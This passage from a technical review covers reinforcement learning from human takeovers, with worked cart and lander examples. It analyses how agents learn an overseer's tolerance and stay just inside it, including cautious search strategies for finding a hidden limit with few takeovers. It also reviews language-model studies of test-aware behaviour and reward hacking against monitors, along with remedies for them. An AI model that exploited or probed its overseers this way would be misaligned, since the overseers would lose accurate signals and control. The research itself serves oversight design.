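|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | Blamed | Wrongly blamed | Wrongly blamed |
| Sirius | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Takeover penalty, at first | Blamed | Blamed more than the wall | Blamed most |
| Takeover penalty, later | Wrongly excused | Cleared | Blamed |
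| LfDI | Blamed most | Blamed slightly | Cleared |
| PPL and PHIL | Wrongly excused | Not used | Rejected as a next move |
| Q-OIL | No blame or credit | No blame or credit | No blame or credit |

LfDI comes closest to the right answer, but the overseer in this example follows LfDI's own takeover rule. If the overseer instead watched a forecast and reacted at once, PPL would assign the blame to the first move towards the wall, before the cart had made it.

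When crashes are the main concern, wrongly excusing an action usually does more damage than wrongly blaming one. EIL's cars were the fastest, at 2.77 units per second, but failed in every highway run. LfDI's cars averaged 2.23 units per second, slightly slower than HG-DAgger's, but travelled almost twice as far before their runs ended.

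## What an agent learns when trained only to avoid takeovers

An agent can learn exactly which actions lead to takeovers, avoid them all, and still be useless. For example, a cart that never leaves its parking bay avoids them too. Whether the agent also does its job depends on what the overseer objects to and what else the agent has learned from.

### Takeovers as the only reward

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) is the simplest version of the idea because the agent's only reward is a penalty of −1 before each takeover. Luo and colleagues train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on these rewards, using both the agent's actions and the overseer's.

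RLIF's agent can become much better than its overseer, which an agent that copies corrections can hardly do, because the overseer only has to notice mistakes, not correct them well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. RLIF's agent can learn to avoid the situation that made braking necessary, and it need not copy the driver's response if another works better.

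This only works if takeovers tend to follow bad actions. Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for their simulated overseer, who usually takes over when the value gap, judged by a separate reference policy, exceeds δ. If neither the reference policy nor the overseer's own policy would itself provoke takeovers, an agent that minimises takeovers falls short of the best possible value by at most

min(reference policy's shortfall, overseer's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

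where ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from theirs. For example, suppose the best possible value is 10, the reference policy achieves 9 and the overseer achieves 5. With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 1. The agent is then sure of at least 8, while the equivalent bound for DAgger, which relies on the overseer's own control, gives only 4.

The guarantee is weak when the overseer is lenient, because δ applies to each step and small losses add up. For the cart, δ was 5 and drifting had a value gap of 3. If the cart drifts at every step, the gap never exceeds δ, yet with γ = 0.9 the cart loses 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 compared with the reference policy.

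### Good judgment and poor control

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks with overseers of different skill levels. In the scores below, 100 is expert performance.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
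| Walking | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The agents clearly surpassed the weak overseers. However, those overseers were weak only at control. In the walking task, the reference policy that decided when to take over scored about 110, even when the overseer scored 20. Luo and colleagues also tried worse reference policies:

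| Overseer's own score | Reference policy at 110 | At 60 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 86 | 79 |
| About 20 | 103 | 67 | 34 |

With a weak overseer, the result was either 34 or 103, depending on the quality of the judgment. RLIF therefore suits people who can recognise good behaviour but not produce it, and is much less useful to people who can do neither.

The hopping agent scored 75 even with a weak overseer and random takeovers, which contain no information about value. It had probably learned from its starting data, 50 expert runs with a reward of 0 at every step. Simply copying those runs gave a score of 65. So even without a task reward, RLIF's agents had information about the task besides the takeovers.

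RLIF also worked with a human overseer and a real robot arm. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in every test after six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of tests after seven rounds. The operator took over whenever the arm seemed to be doing poorly, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so an arm that did nothing would presumably have provoked a takeover.

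### The geometry of avoiding takeovers

Many overseers are less demanding. A safety driver may step in to prevent a crash but tolerate a car that drives too slowly. Pronovost and colleagues study this problem with an overseer who can only stop the agent, which ends the run.

Their analysis describes an agent by its *visitation distribution*, the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Let μ(s, a) be that share and φ(s, a) the probability that the overseer takes over. Then

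takeover rate = Σ μ(s, a) φ(s, a)

Suppose the cart spends 60% of its time in the centre, 30% drifting and 10% heading for the wall. With the graded model's takeover probabilities, the takeover rate is 0.6 × 0.007 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.13. The rate is linear in the shares of time, so moving one percentage point from one action to another always changes it by the same amount.

The visitation distributions that an agent can achieve form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a cube. Expected takeovers are a linear function of the visitation distribution, so they reach their minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side of this shape, each of which is called a *face*. If that face is more than a corner, several policies have the fewest takeovers, and minimizing takeovers isn't enough to single one out.

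For a toy example, suppose the cart chooses one of three plans at the start of each run:

| Plan | Takeover probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the load down the centre | 0 | 1 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver the load while scraping the wall | 1 | 0.5 if nobody intervenes |

The mixtures of these plans form a triangle. The takeover rate is the share of runs in which the cart scrapes the wall, so it is zero along the whole edge where the cart always either delivers down the centre or stays parked.

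Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of takeovers by the spread in true reward across this face, the highest reward minus the lowest. The smaller the spread, the more informative the takeovers. In the toy example the spread is 1 − 0 = 1, so a cart that avoids takeovers may or may not deliver anything. If the overseer also took over from a parked cart, the face would shrink to a single corner, the spread would fall to 0, and avoiding takeovers would be enough.

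A small spread doesn't mean the agent learns the overseer's values. Luo and colleagues used RLIF to train an agent to cross a six-by-six grid where every square off the correct route carried a penalty. The agent found the route, but its learned values differed from the true ones.

### What the agent does with its freedom

If several policies avoid every takeover, the learning algorithm determines which one the agent learns. RLIF's algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, which gives the agent a small bonus for *entropy*, or randomness in its actions, to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as this bonus becomes negligible next to the takeover penalty, the agent approaches the most random of these policies. In that limit, RLIF amounts to maximum-entropy learning with a reward of zero, restricted to takeover-free behaviour.

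In the toy example, the cart would deliver its load half the time and stay parked the other half. Random choices do much worse on longer tasks. If the cart must choose the right turn at ten junctions, and the overseer tolerates either turn at each, random choices succeed on average once in 1,024 runs.

The entropy bonus also draws an agent towards places where many different actions are safe. Suppose four engine commands are safe for a spacecraft high above the ground, but only one is safe just before landing. The maximum entropy per step is then ln 4 (about 1.39) high above the ground and 0 just before landing, so the agent does better by staying in the air.

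This may be why the simulated lunar lander avoided the ground when Pronovost and colleagues trained it with RLIF. Their overseer stopped the lander whenever it entered certain regions of the state space that an expert never visited, including one defined by vertical speed. The agents learned to avoid the stops, but their behaviour varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect when many policies satisfy the objective equally well. On another task, a simulated running robot bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

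In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem with people choosing when to take over and a program supplying the corrections. They trained two versions of RLIF to open a simulated cabinet, the original and one that also received a reward for success. The two performed similarly for about 3,000 training steps, then the original rapidly got worse. *GAINS* concludes that the original had mainly learned to avoid takeovers.

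### Staying close to a prior policy

Most agents already have some idea of their task before anyone supervises them, from demonstrations or practice in simulation. RLIF can start from such a *prior policy*, but nothing in its objective stops the agent from forgetting it. Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), adds a penalty for departing from it. RIFT maximises the discounted sum of

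−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the prior policy and ω sets how much it counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln π(a | s) − ln π₀(a | s) over the agent's actions. It is zero when the two policies are the same.

The penalty is equivalent to a reward of ω ln π₀(a | s) for each action plus an entropy bonus, so actions that are more probable under the prior π₀ receive more reward. The prior thus substitutes for the missing task reward. When ω is 0, RIFT becomes RLIF.

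Suppose the cart's prior policy delivers the load down the centre in 50% of runs, stays parked in 10% and scrapes the wall in 40%. In a one-step problem like this, RIFT multiplies each prior probability by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Method | Down the centre | Stay parked | Scrape the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| RLIF, in the limit | 50% | 50% | 0% |
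| RIFT, ω close to 0 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| RIFT, ω = 0.5 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| RIFT, ω = 100 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

RLIF avoids every takeover, and so does RIFT with a small ω, but RIFT keeps the prior's five-to-one preference for delivering over parking. With ω = 100, the cart's behavior barely changes.

RIFT comes with a guarantee that the new policy provokes no more takeovers than the prior. The proof is short. The prior has a KL penalty of zero, so its total is just minus its takeovers. RIFT picks the policy with the highest total, which gives

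new takeovers + ω × KL ≤ prior takeovers

Since KL is never negative, the new policy can't have more takeovers.

The guarantee does not cover task performance, which can even fall. If the cart scraped the wall in 90% of runs under the prior and parked in the rest, its average reward without an overseer would be 0.45. Because the cart never drives down the centre under this prior, RIFT with a small ω would leave it parked, with no takeovers and a reward of 0.

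Another theorem describes when a small update should help. It measures how far the agent is from an expert by comparing their action probabilities in the states the expert visits. To a first approximation, penalising takeovers reduces this distance if

Σ φ(s, a) [μ_agent(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a)] > 0

The condition is that the overseer would take over from the agent more often than from the expert. A merely cautious overseer can satisfy it, but one who always stops the agent just before it finishes would not, because an expert reaches that point more often.

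### Late, inattentive and nervous overseers

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods on the lunar lander with simulated overseers. In the main experiment, the prior policy landed successfully about half the time, and the overseer stopped the lander when the value gap exceeded a threshold of 1, 3 or 5. RIFT had the higher success rate at all three thresholds. The improvement was greatest with lenient overseers, whose stops gave the agent the least information.

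They also made the overseer late or unreliable:

| Overseer | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Reacts 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 90% of good runs for no reason | 67% | 91% |
| Stops 99% of good runs for no reason | 59% | 61% |

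Missed stops do little harm because they only reduce the average penalty. A false alarm ends the run, so the agent also cannot learn from what would have come next.

The results for delay are impressive, but the delays tested are short by human standards. The lander simulator runs at 50 steps a second, so 64 steps is about 1.3 seconds, far less than some robot operators wait. Timing also varies within the same person. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

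The overseer can object to behaviour that the task seems to require. In one test, the rule about vertical speed overlapped with how the expert landed. RIFT's agents learned to come down very slowly, and sometimes circled back for another attempt when the first failed. Neither the expert nor the prior policy had done this. RIFT still failed when neither source covered a problem. For example, some landers crashed when the overseer watched only horizontal movement.

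All this can fail if the learning algorithm is programmed to count no further reward after a stop. That seems a natural choice because a stop ends the run, but it means the agent loses all its future reward at every stop, and this loss can outweigh the prior. Pronovost and colleagues found that agents trained this way avoided stops and failed at the task even when the takeover penalty was zero. Their solution is to end the run but calculate the value of the next state as if the run had continued.

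### When the prior adds nothing

RIFT needs a prior that contains information the takeovers lack. Pronovost and colleagues trained one prior only to avoid takeovers, and it succeeded about half the time, much like the prior in the main experiment. With this prior, RIFT did not meaningfully improve on RLIF, because the prior and the overseer conveyed the same information. With a random prior, RIFT did worse than RLIF.

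The engineer must also choose ω, although values within a factor of about ten of the best one worked nearly as well. The best ω was larger when takeovers were less informative. The engineer can't calculate informativeness directly because that requires the true reward. But testing the trained agent on the task without an overseer makes it easy to spot a cart that has stopped provoking takeovers and also stopped delivering.

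All these experiments used simulated overseers. In the main ones, the overseer used an optimal policy to decide when to stop the agent, and the priors were copies of that policy, of varying quality, so the prior and the overseer agreed about the task by design. A real robot's prior may come from demonstrations by someone with different habits, or from a simulator that rewards the wrong thing, and RIFT would preserve those faults wherever the overseer tolerated them.

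### Adding a reward for the task

If the engineer can recognise success, rewarding it will distinguish the parked cart from the one that delivers. Emergency stops can then be used to cut off unhelpful exploration, as in *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019), which combined them with an ordinary reward. Its agents needed far less experience, but their final policy was slightly worse.

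The engineer still has to balance the reward for success against the penalty for takeovers. Zhang and colleagues give 10 for success and −1 for the action before a takeover. Ignoring discounting, a run that succeeds after three takeovers earns 7, while a robot that stays parked earns 0. When they changed the training so that large rewards had less influence, the robot had fewer safety violations, but its success rate fell by 30.7%.

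*Res-HIL* (2026) also limits the takeover penalty. It penalises several actions before each of the first few takeovers in a run, the last action most heavily. The total penalty therefore can't outweigh the reward for success, but later takeovers in that run carry no penalty.

A task reward also gives the agent a reason to prefer one takeover-free policy over another. This helps if the reward matches what the overseer wants, but if it doesn't, the agent may pursue a different goal while doing just enough to avoid a takeover.

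## Agents that learn the overseer's tolerance and stay just inside it

Suppose the delivery cart's task reward rises by 1 for every extra 0.1 m/s of speed. Driving at 1 m/s is worth 9 to the overseer, and every extra 0.1 m/s lowers that value by 1 because people in the corridor have less time to step aside. The cart's top speed is 1.6 m/s, the overseer's tolerance is 4, and a takeover cancels the cart's reward.

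| Speed | Cart's payoff | Overseer's value | Overseer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0 | 9 | Leaves the cart alone |
| 1.2 m/s | 2 | 7 | Leaves the cart alone |
| 1.5 m/s | 5 | 4 | Leaves the cart alone |
| 1.6 m/s | 0 instead of 6 | 3 | Takes over |

A cart that knows the tolerance will drive at 1.5 m/s, which gives the overseer a value of exactly 4. The log will contain no takeovers, although the overseer would much prefer 1 m/s.

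### Why the edge attracts

The cart is solving a constrained problem. If u is its own payoff, it looks for the action that

maximises u(a), subject to Q(s, a) ≥ τ

The solution lies exactly at τ if, from any action valued above τ, the cart could gain a little by switching to a slightly different action that the overseer values a little less. A small enough switch would keep the value at or above τ and so wouldn't provoke a takeover, which means no action valued above τ can be the cart's best.

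This argument assumes that the agent has finely graded options. A cart that could only drive at 1.0, 1.3 or 1.6 m/s would choose 1.3, which is worth 6 to the overseer. The argument also assumes that the agent's preferences conflict with the overseer's. If the cart's own payoff peaked at 1.2 m/s, it would drive at 1.2 whether the tolerance was 4 or −40.

Agents trained under an explicit limit behave similarly. In constrained reinforcement learning, an engineer sets a budget for the total harm an agent may do in an episode. *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tests for agents that see through a camera, reports that one standard method stayed close to whatever budget it was given and earned less reward when the budget was tighter. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that changing the budget had little effect in most of its speed-limit tasks but a clear effect in others, which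 would be expected if reward conflicted with the limit in only some tasks. The engineer gave these agents their limit, whereas an agent under a human overseer has to infer it.

### The safety margin

An agent that is unsure of τ will leave a margin above its best guess. Let its belief about τ be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let K be the agent's total loss from a takeover, including lost earnings. For simplicity, K is the same at every speed. If the agent gives the overseer a value of q, the overseer takes over when τ is above q.

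Each extra unit of value for the overseer costs the cart 1. At the best q, that cost exactly balances the takeovers it prevents:

1 = K × (probability density of τ at q)

Solving this for the normal distribution gives the margin between q and the agent's best guess:

q − μ = σ √(2 ln(K / (2.51σ)))

where 2.51 is √(2π). With μ = 4, this works out as follows:

| Cost of a takeover, K | Uncertainty, σ | Speed | Overseer's value | Takeover probability |
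|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.38 m/s | 5.18 | 12% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.30 m/s | 6.04 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.23 m/s | 6.72 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.38 m/s | 5.18 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.47 m/s | 4.30 | 0.2% |

Increasing the takeover penalty K widens the margin, but slowly. Raising K from 20 to 100 slows the cart by only 0.07 m/s. If K is below about 2.5σ, keeping any margin loses the cart more than it gains, so the cart drives at top speed.

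The rows with K = 20 are more worrying. As the cart learns the tolerance and σ falls from 1 to 0.1, takeovers become about thirteen times rarer, but the overseer's value drops from 6.04 to 4.30. An engineer who tracks only the takeover rate would think the cart was steadily improving.

### What the overseer falls back on

Political scientists have studied a similar problem since 1978, when *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal) analysed public spending votes in which one party controls the proposal. This party, the "setter", might be a school superintendent, and it wants the largest possible budget. Voters can only accept the proposal or reject it in favour of a fallback budget fixed by law. The setter knows what the voters want and proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept.

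Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 100 and a budget is worse the further it is from 100 in either direction. The voter will accept a budget of up to 140 if the fallback is 60, and up to 200 if the fallback is 0. A lower fallback therefore leads to a higher budget, as long as the fallback is below the voter's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, even though the best size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on the state of the old one.

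An overseer's tolerance is the value below which they take control, and it is lower when their fallback (what happens after a takeover) is poor. If better controls improve the fallback and raise the tolerance from 4 to 7, a cart that knows the tolerance has to slow down from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s to avoid a takeover, with no change to its reward.

Oregon provides some evidence that this works on setters. Before 1987, its school districts often faced a fallback budget of zero or nearly zero. A "safety net" then raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback as a threat.

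The comparison has limits, because a superintendent makes one proposal to voters whose wishes are known, while a cart makes ten decisions a second and its overseer's wishes are unknown. Romer and Rosenthal (1979) later added uncertain turnout and sequences of elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*.

### Finding the limit from yes and no

An agent can learn a hidden limit from few takeovers. Robert Kleinberg and Thomson Leighton studied an equivalent problem in 2003. In its simplest version, a seller repeatedly offers an item to buyers who will all pay up to the same secret limit, between 0 and 1, and sees only whether each one buys. The price corresponds to the cart's speed, the limit to the fastest speed the overseer tolerates, and a refusal to a takeover.

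Paes Leme and Schneider (2018) explain in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* that a price slightly below the buyer's limit loses a little revenue, while a price slightly above it loses the whole sale. Kleinberg and Leighton's seller therefore starts at the bottom of the remaining range and raises the price in small steps, instead of using the more obvious binary search, which always tries the middle. If the range has width Δ, each step is about Δ².

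For example, suppose the range is 1/16 wide, so the steps are 1/256. The seller can take at most 16 steps before reaching the top, and each accepted price is at most 1/16 too low, so the seller loses at most 1 in total on accepted prices. The first refusal costs at most another 1 and shrinks the range to 1/256. The next refusal shrinks it to 1/65,536. Starting from a range of 1/2, five refusals locate the limit to better than one part in a million, where binary search could need about twenty.

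Over T sales, the cautious seller's total loss grows only as log log T, and no method can do better in the worst case. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) calls binary search exponentially worse, since its loss can grow as log T. A cart that searched like the cautious seller would provoke a few early takeovers and then drive at the limit of the overseer's tolerance for years.

An inconsistent overseer is much harder to learn from. When customers' limits vary at random, the unavoidable loss grows as √T, where T is the number of customers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts this at about 100 customers' worth of revenue after 10,000 customers. If an opponent chooses the limits, the loss grows as T^(2/3), or roughly 460 customers' worth. Human overseers are surely closer to the random case than to the case where limits are fixed.

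### A car that prevents takeovers

Zhong and colleagues fitted their accumulation model of distrust so that they could train a car that drivers would take over from less often. They wanted fewer takeovers partly to avoid disrupting the traffic behind. Drivers in their driving simulator tended to brake sharply when they took over, and in a simulation of five human-driven cars following behind, the disturbance grew as it passed from car to car.

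Zhong and colleagues use soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind RLIF, with a reward that subtracts penalties for:

- the difference U between the car's driving and the driver's own, which is what feeds distrust in their model
- speed disturbances that grow from the car ahead to the automated car, or from the automated car to the one behind
- a gap of zero or less to the car ahead, which means a collision
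- exceeding 60 mph

The goals partly conflict, because human drivers amplify disturbances and a car that copies them will too. In 2,000 simulated drives, the trained car provoked over 12% fewer takeovers than the driving simulator's controller and over 30% fewer than a controller fitted to real automated cars. It also passed on smaller disturbances than either controller. The simulated drivers had held-out parameters but followed the same model of distrust used in training, so the experiment can't show that real drivers would take over less.

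Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reducing takeovers may also reduce the driver's freedom and perhaps safety. They reply that the controller makes the car drive more as the driver prefers, that it aims to reduce only unnecessary takeovers, and that drivers can still take over whenever they like. When they do, the change of control is smoother than with the other controllers.

The reply is convincing about the driver's freedom to take over, since nothing blocks the button, but less so about safety, because the reward doesn't distinguish necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. The safety penalty applies only once there is no gap left, so the car avoids following at half a metre mainly because the driver wouldn't follow that closely. If the driver tailgates, the first penalty pushes the car to tailgate too.

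Still, this controller has little incentive to settle at the edge of the driver's tolerance, because Zhong and colleagues penalise the difference in driving at every moment. Reducing that difference lowers the penalty even when the driver is nowhere near taking over. A car penalised only for takeovers could let distrust build up to just below the bound, as long as the journey ended before distrust crossed it.

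### A driving function that adapts to its driver

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested adaptation on people. The driving function, developed at Porsche, controls a car's speed using map data about bends and speed limits. Drivers can override it with the pedals or change its set speed.

After each drive, the adaptive version revises its planned speeds wherever the driver used the pedals. It first stretches the driver's correction backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds, to allow for late reactions. It then averages the result with its previous plan, because people tend to overcorrect, and smooths the curve. Changes to the set speed carry over directly.

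The 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, drove a 4.5 km country road in a moving simulator. Each made three drives with the standard version, two in which they could intervene and one in which they couldn't, and then rated it. They did the same with the adaptive version, which had already learned from their second standard drive.

| Measure | Standard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
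| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with its speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time using the pedals | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Share of time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

Forty of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive version's speeds. Set-speed changes fell partly because the adaptive version remembers earlier changes, so only new ones are counted. The pedal figures are therefore the better guide. Everyone also drove the standard version first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

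Drivers complained most about poor communication. The display could show 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something it had learned. Several drivers preferred the adaptive version's speeds but were happier overall with the standard version, and gave this mismatch as their main reason. The function also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found it irritating to undo what it had learned. The adaptive version can also learn to exceed the speed limit, which the standard version never does. The driver may like this, but it also affects other people on the road.

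### Telling adaptation from exploitation

Both the adaptive car and the speeding cart use takeovers to predict what a person will accept. The car uses the prediction to give the driver more of what they want, while the cart uses it to find the least the person will accept. Takeovers become rarer in both cases, so an engineer needs another measure of value, which Schwager and colleagues got by asking the drivers.

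Behaviour can also show whether an agent is trying to please the overseer or staying just inside their tolerance. If the overseer becomes more lenient, the first kind of agent has no reason to change, while the second will move to the new limit. An agent can also use its estimate of the tolerance to involve the overseer more. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the agent learns when a person would probably step in and asks for help at those moments.

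The recent evidence of exploitation comes mostly from language models, where the overseer is usually a reviewer or a monitoring program. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) review findings from 2024 and 2025 in which models complied with rules selectively, or behaved differently when they inferred that someone was testing them. They compare this to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it. They argue that a large enough gain outweighs a training penalty, and that the penalty applies only when somebody notices the violation. They don't claim that every trained model behaves this way.

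Experimental results are mixed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simply penalising a model whenever a monitor raised an alarm did not stop it from gaming its reward. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that depends on whether the model is overseen, even when every training episode is monitored, so unnoticed violations can't be the whole explanation. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), task rewards could reinforce rule-breaking even in agents that had been given the rules, but a simple penalty based on reliable checks reduced profitable violations, and the agents did more useful work than before training.

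These experiments support the general idea that agents can learn the limits of their oversight, but none of them measures how close an agent stays to a human overseer's tolerance. That the cart settles at exactly 4 is still a theoretical prediction.

### Remedies

*Graded feedback* gives the agent a reason to do better than τ. Suppose the overseer rates each quiet run and the cart earns w for every unit of value in the rating. Speeding up from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s still earns the cart 5, but it now loses 5w from the rating, so it drives at 1.0 m/s if w is above 1 and at 1.5 m/s, as before, if w is below 1. Detailed feedback can also help an agent that is working against its reviewers. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, found that agents instructed to get past a review panel succeeded in 40.5% of cases with detailed feedback and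 20.3% with a bare rejection, though the agents with detailed feedback also received a history of their attempts.

*Random review of quiet periods* can catch poor runs in which the overseer did not take control. Suppose a reviewer checks 5% of the runs without takeovers and penalises any worth less than 7 to the overseer. Driving at 1.5 m/s instead of 1.2 earns the cart 3 more, so the penalty must exceed 3/0.05 = 60 to outweigh the gain on average. If the reviewer recognises only half of the bad runs, the penalty must exceed 120. The reviewer must also apply a stricter standard than the overseer's tolerance, or they will approve everything the overseer let pass.

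*A separate task objective* gives the agent no reason to stay near the edge of the overseer's tolerance if it removes the conflict between the agent's reward and the overseer's preferences. If the cart were rewarded only for undamaged deliveries, it would have no reason to go faster than the overseer liked. A separate source of information about the task also let Pronovost and colleagues' lander avoid takeovers by landing instead of staying in the air. But an engineer who could write down everything the overseer cares about would have little need for takeovers.

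*Changing tolerances* keep the agent uncertain. In the margin table, raising σ from 0.1 to 1 with K = 20 improves the overseer's value from 4.30 to 6.04, but takeovers also rise from 0.2% to 2.1% of cases. By the same formula, the margin is widest when σ is about K/4. Beyond that, more uncertainty makes the agent less careful, because takeovers become too hard to avoid.

In pricing theory too, a moving limit is harder to exploit. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) studies sales to a buyer whose limit can change by up to ε at each step. The seller's average loss never vanishes, however long the sales continue. It is of the order of √ε if an opponent controls the changes and ε^(2/3) if they are random, which for ε = 0.01 gives roughly 10% and 5% of the highest possible price. The seller mostly prices at the bottom of the estimated range. If the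 limit's rate of change is unknown, the seller also tries the top in randomly chosen rounds, to check whether the limit has risen. A cart that copied this strategy would drive more cautiously most of the time but occasionally test the overseer by going too fast, which might be unacceptable near people. Changing the limit deliberately also makes the log harder for the engineer to read, unless the overseer records the changes.

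Keeping a tolerance secret protects the overseer less than one might hope, because an agent that searches cautiously can find a fixed tolerance while triggering only a few takeovers. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who makes repeated offers to someone with a veto and private preferences. When both are patient, secrecy can remove most of the proposer's power, but under some conditions there are also outcomes in which the proposer does as well as if they could commit to all their offers in advance.

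An overseer can take over even from behaviour they would tolerate, to teach the agent a stricter limit. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyses buyers who use this kind of tactic, such as refusing a fair price today to get a lower one tomorrow. According to *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014), every pricing method must lose a substantial amount to some strategic buyer, and the amount grows with the buyer's patience. An overseer who uses the tactic does extra work now to get a more careful agent later. But the takeovers no longer show what the overseer finds unacceptable, so an engineer who fits a threshold model to them will underestimate the overseer's tolerance.

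Baum and colleagues recommend removing options that lead to the worst outcomes instead of penalising them. A governor that limits the cart to 1.2 m/s guarantees the overseer a value of 7, whatever the cart has learned about them. This works only for dangers that an engineer can specify in advance, and speed is unusually easy to specify.
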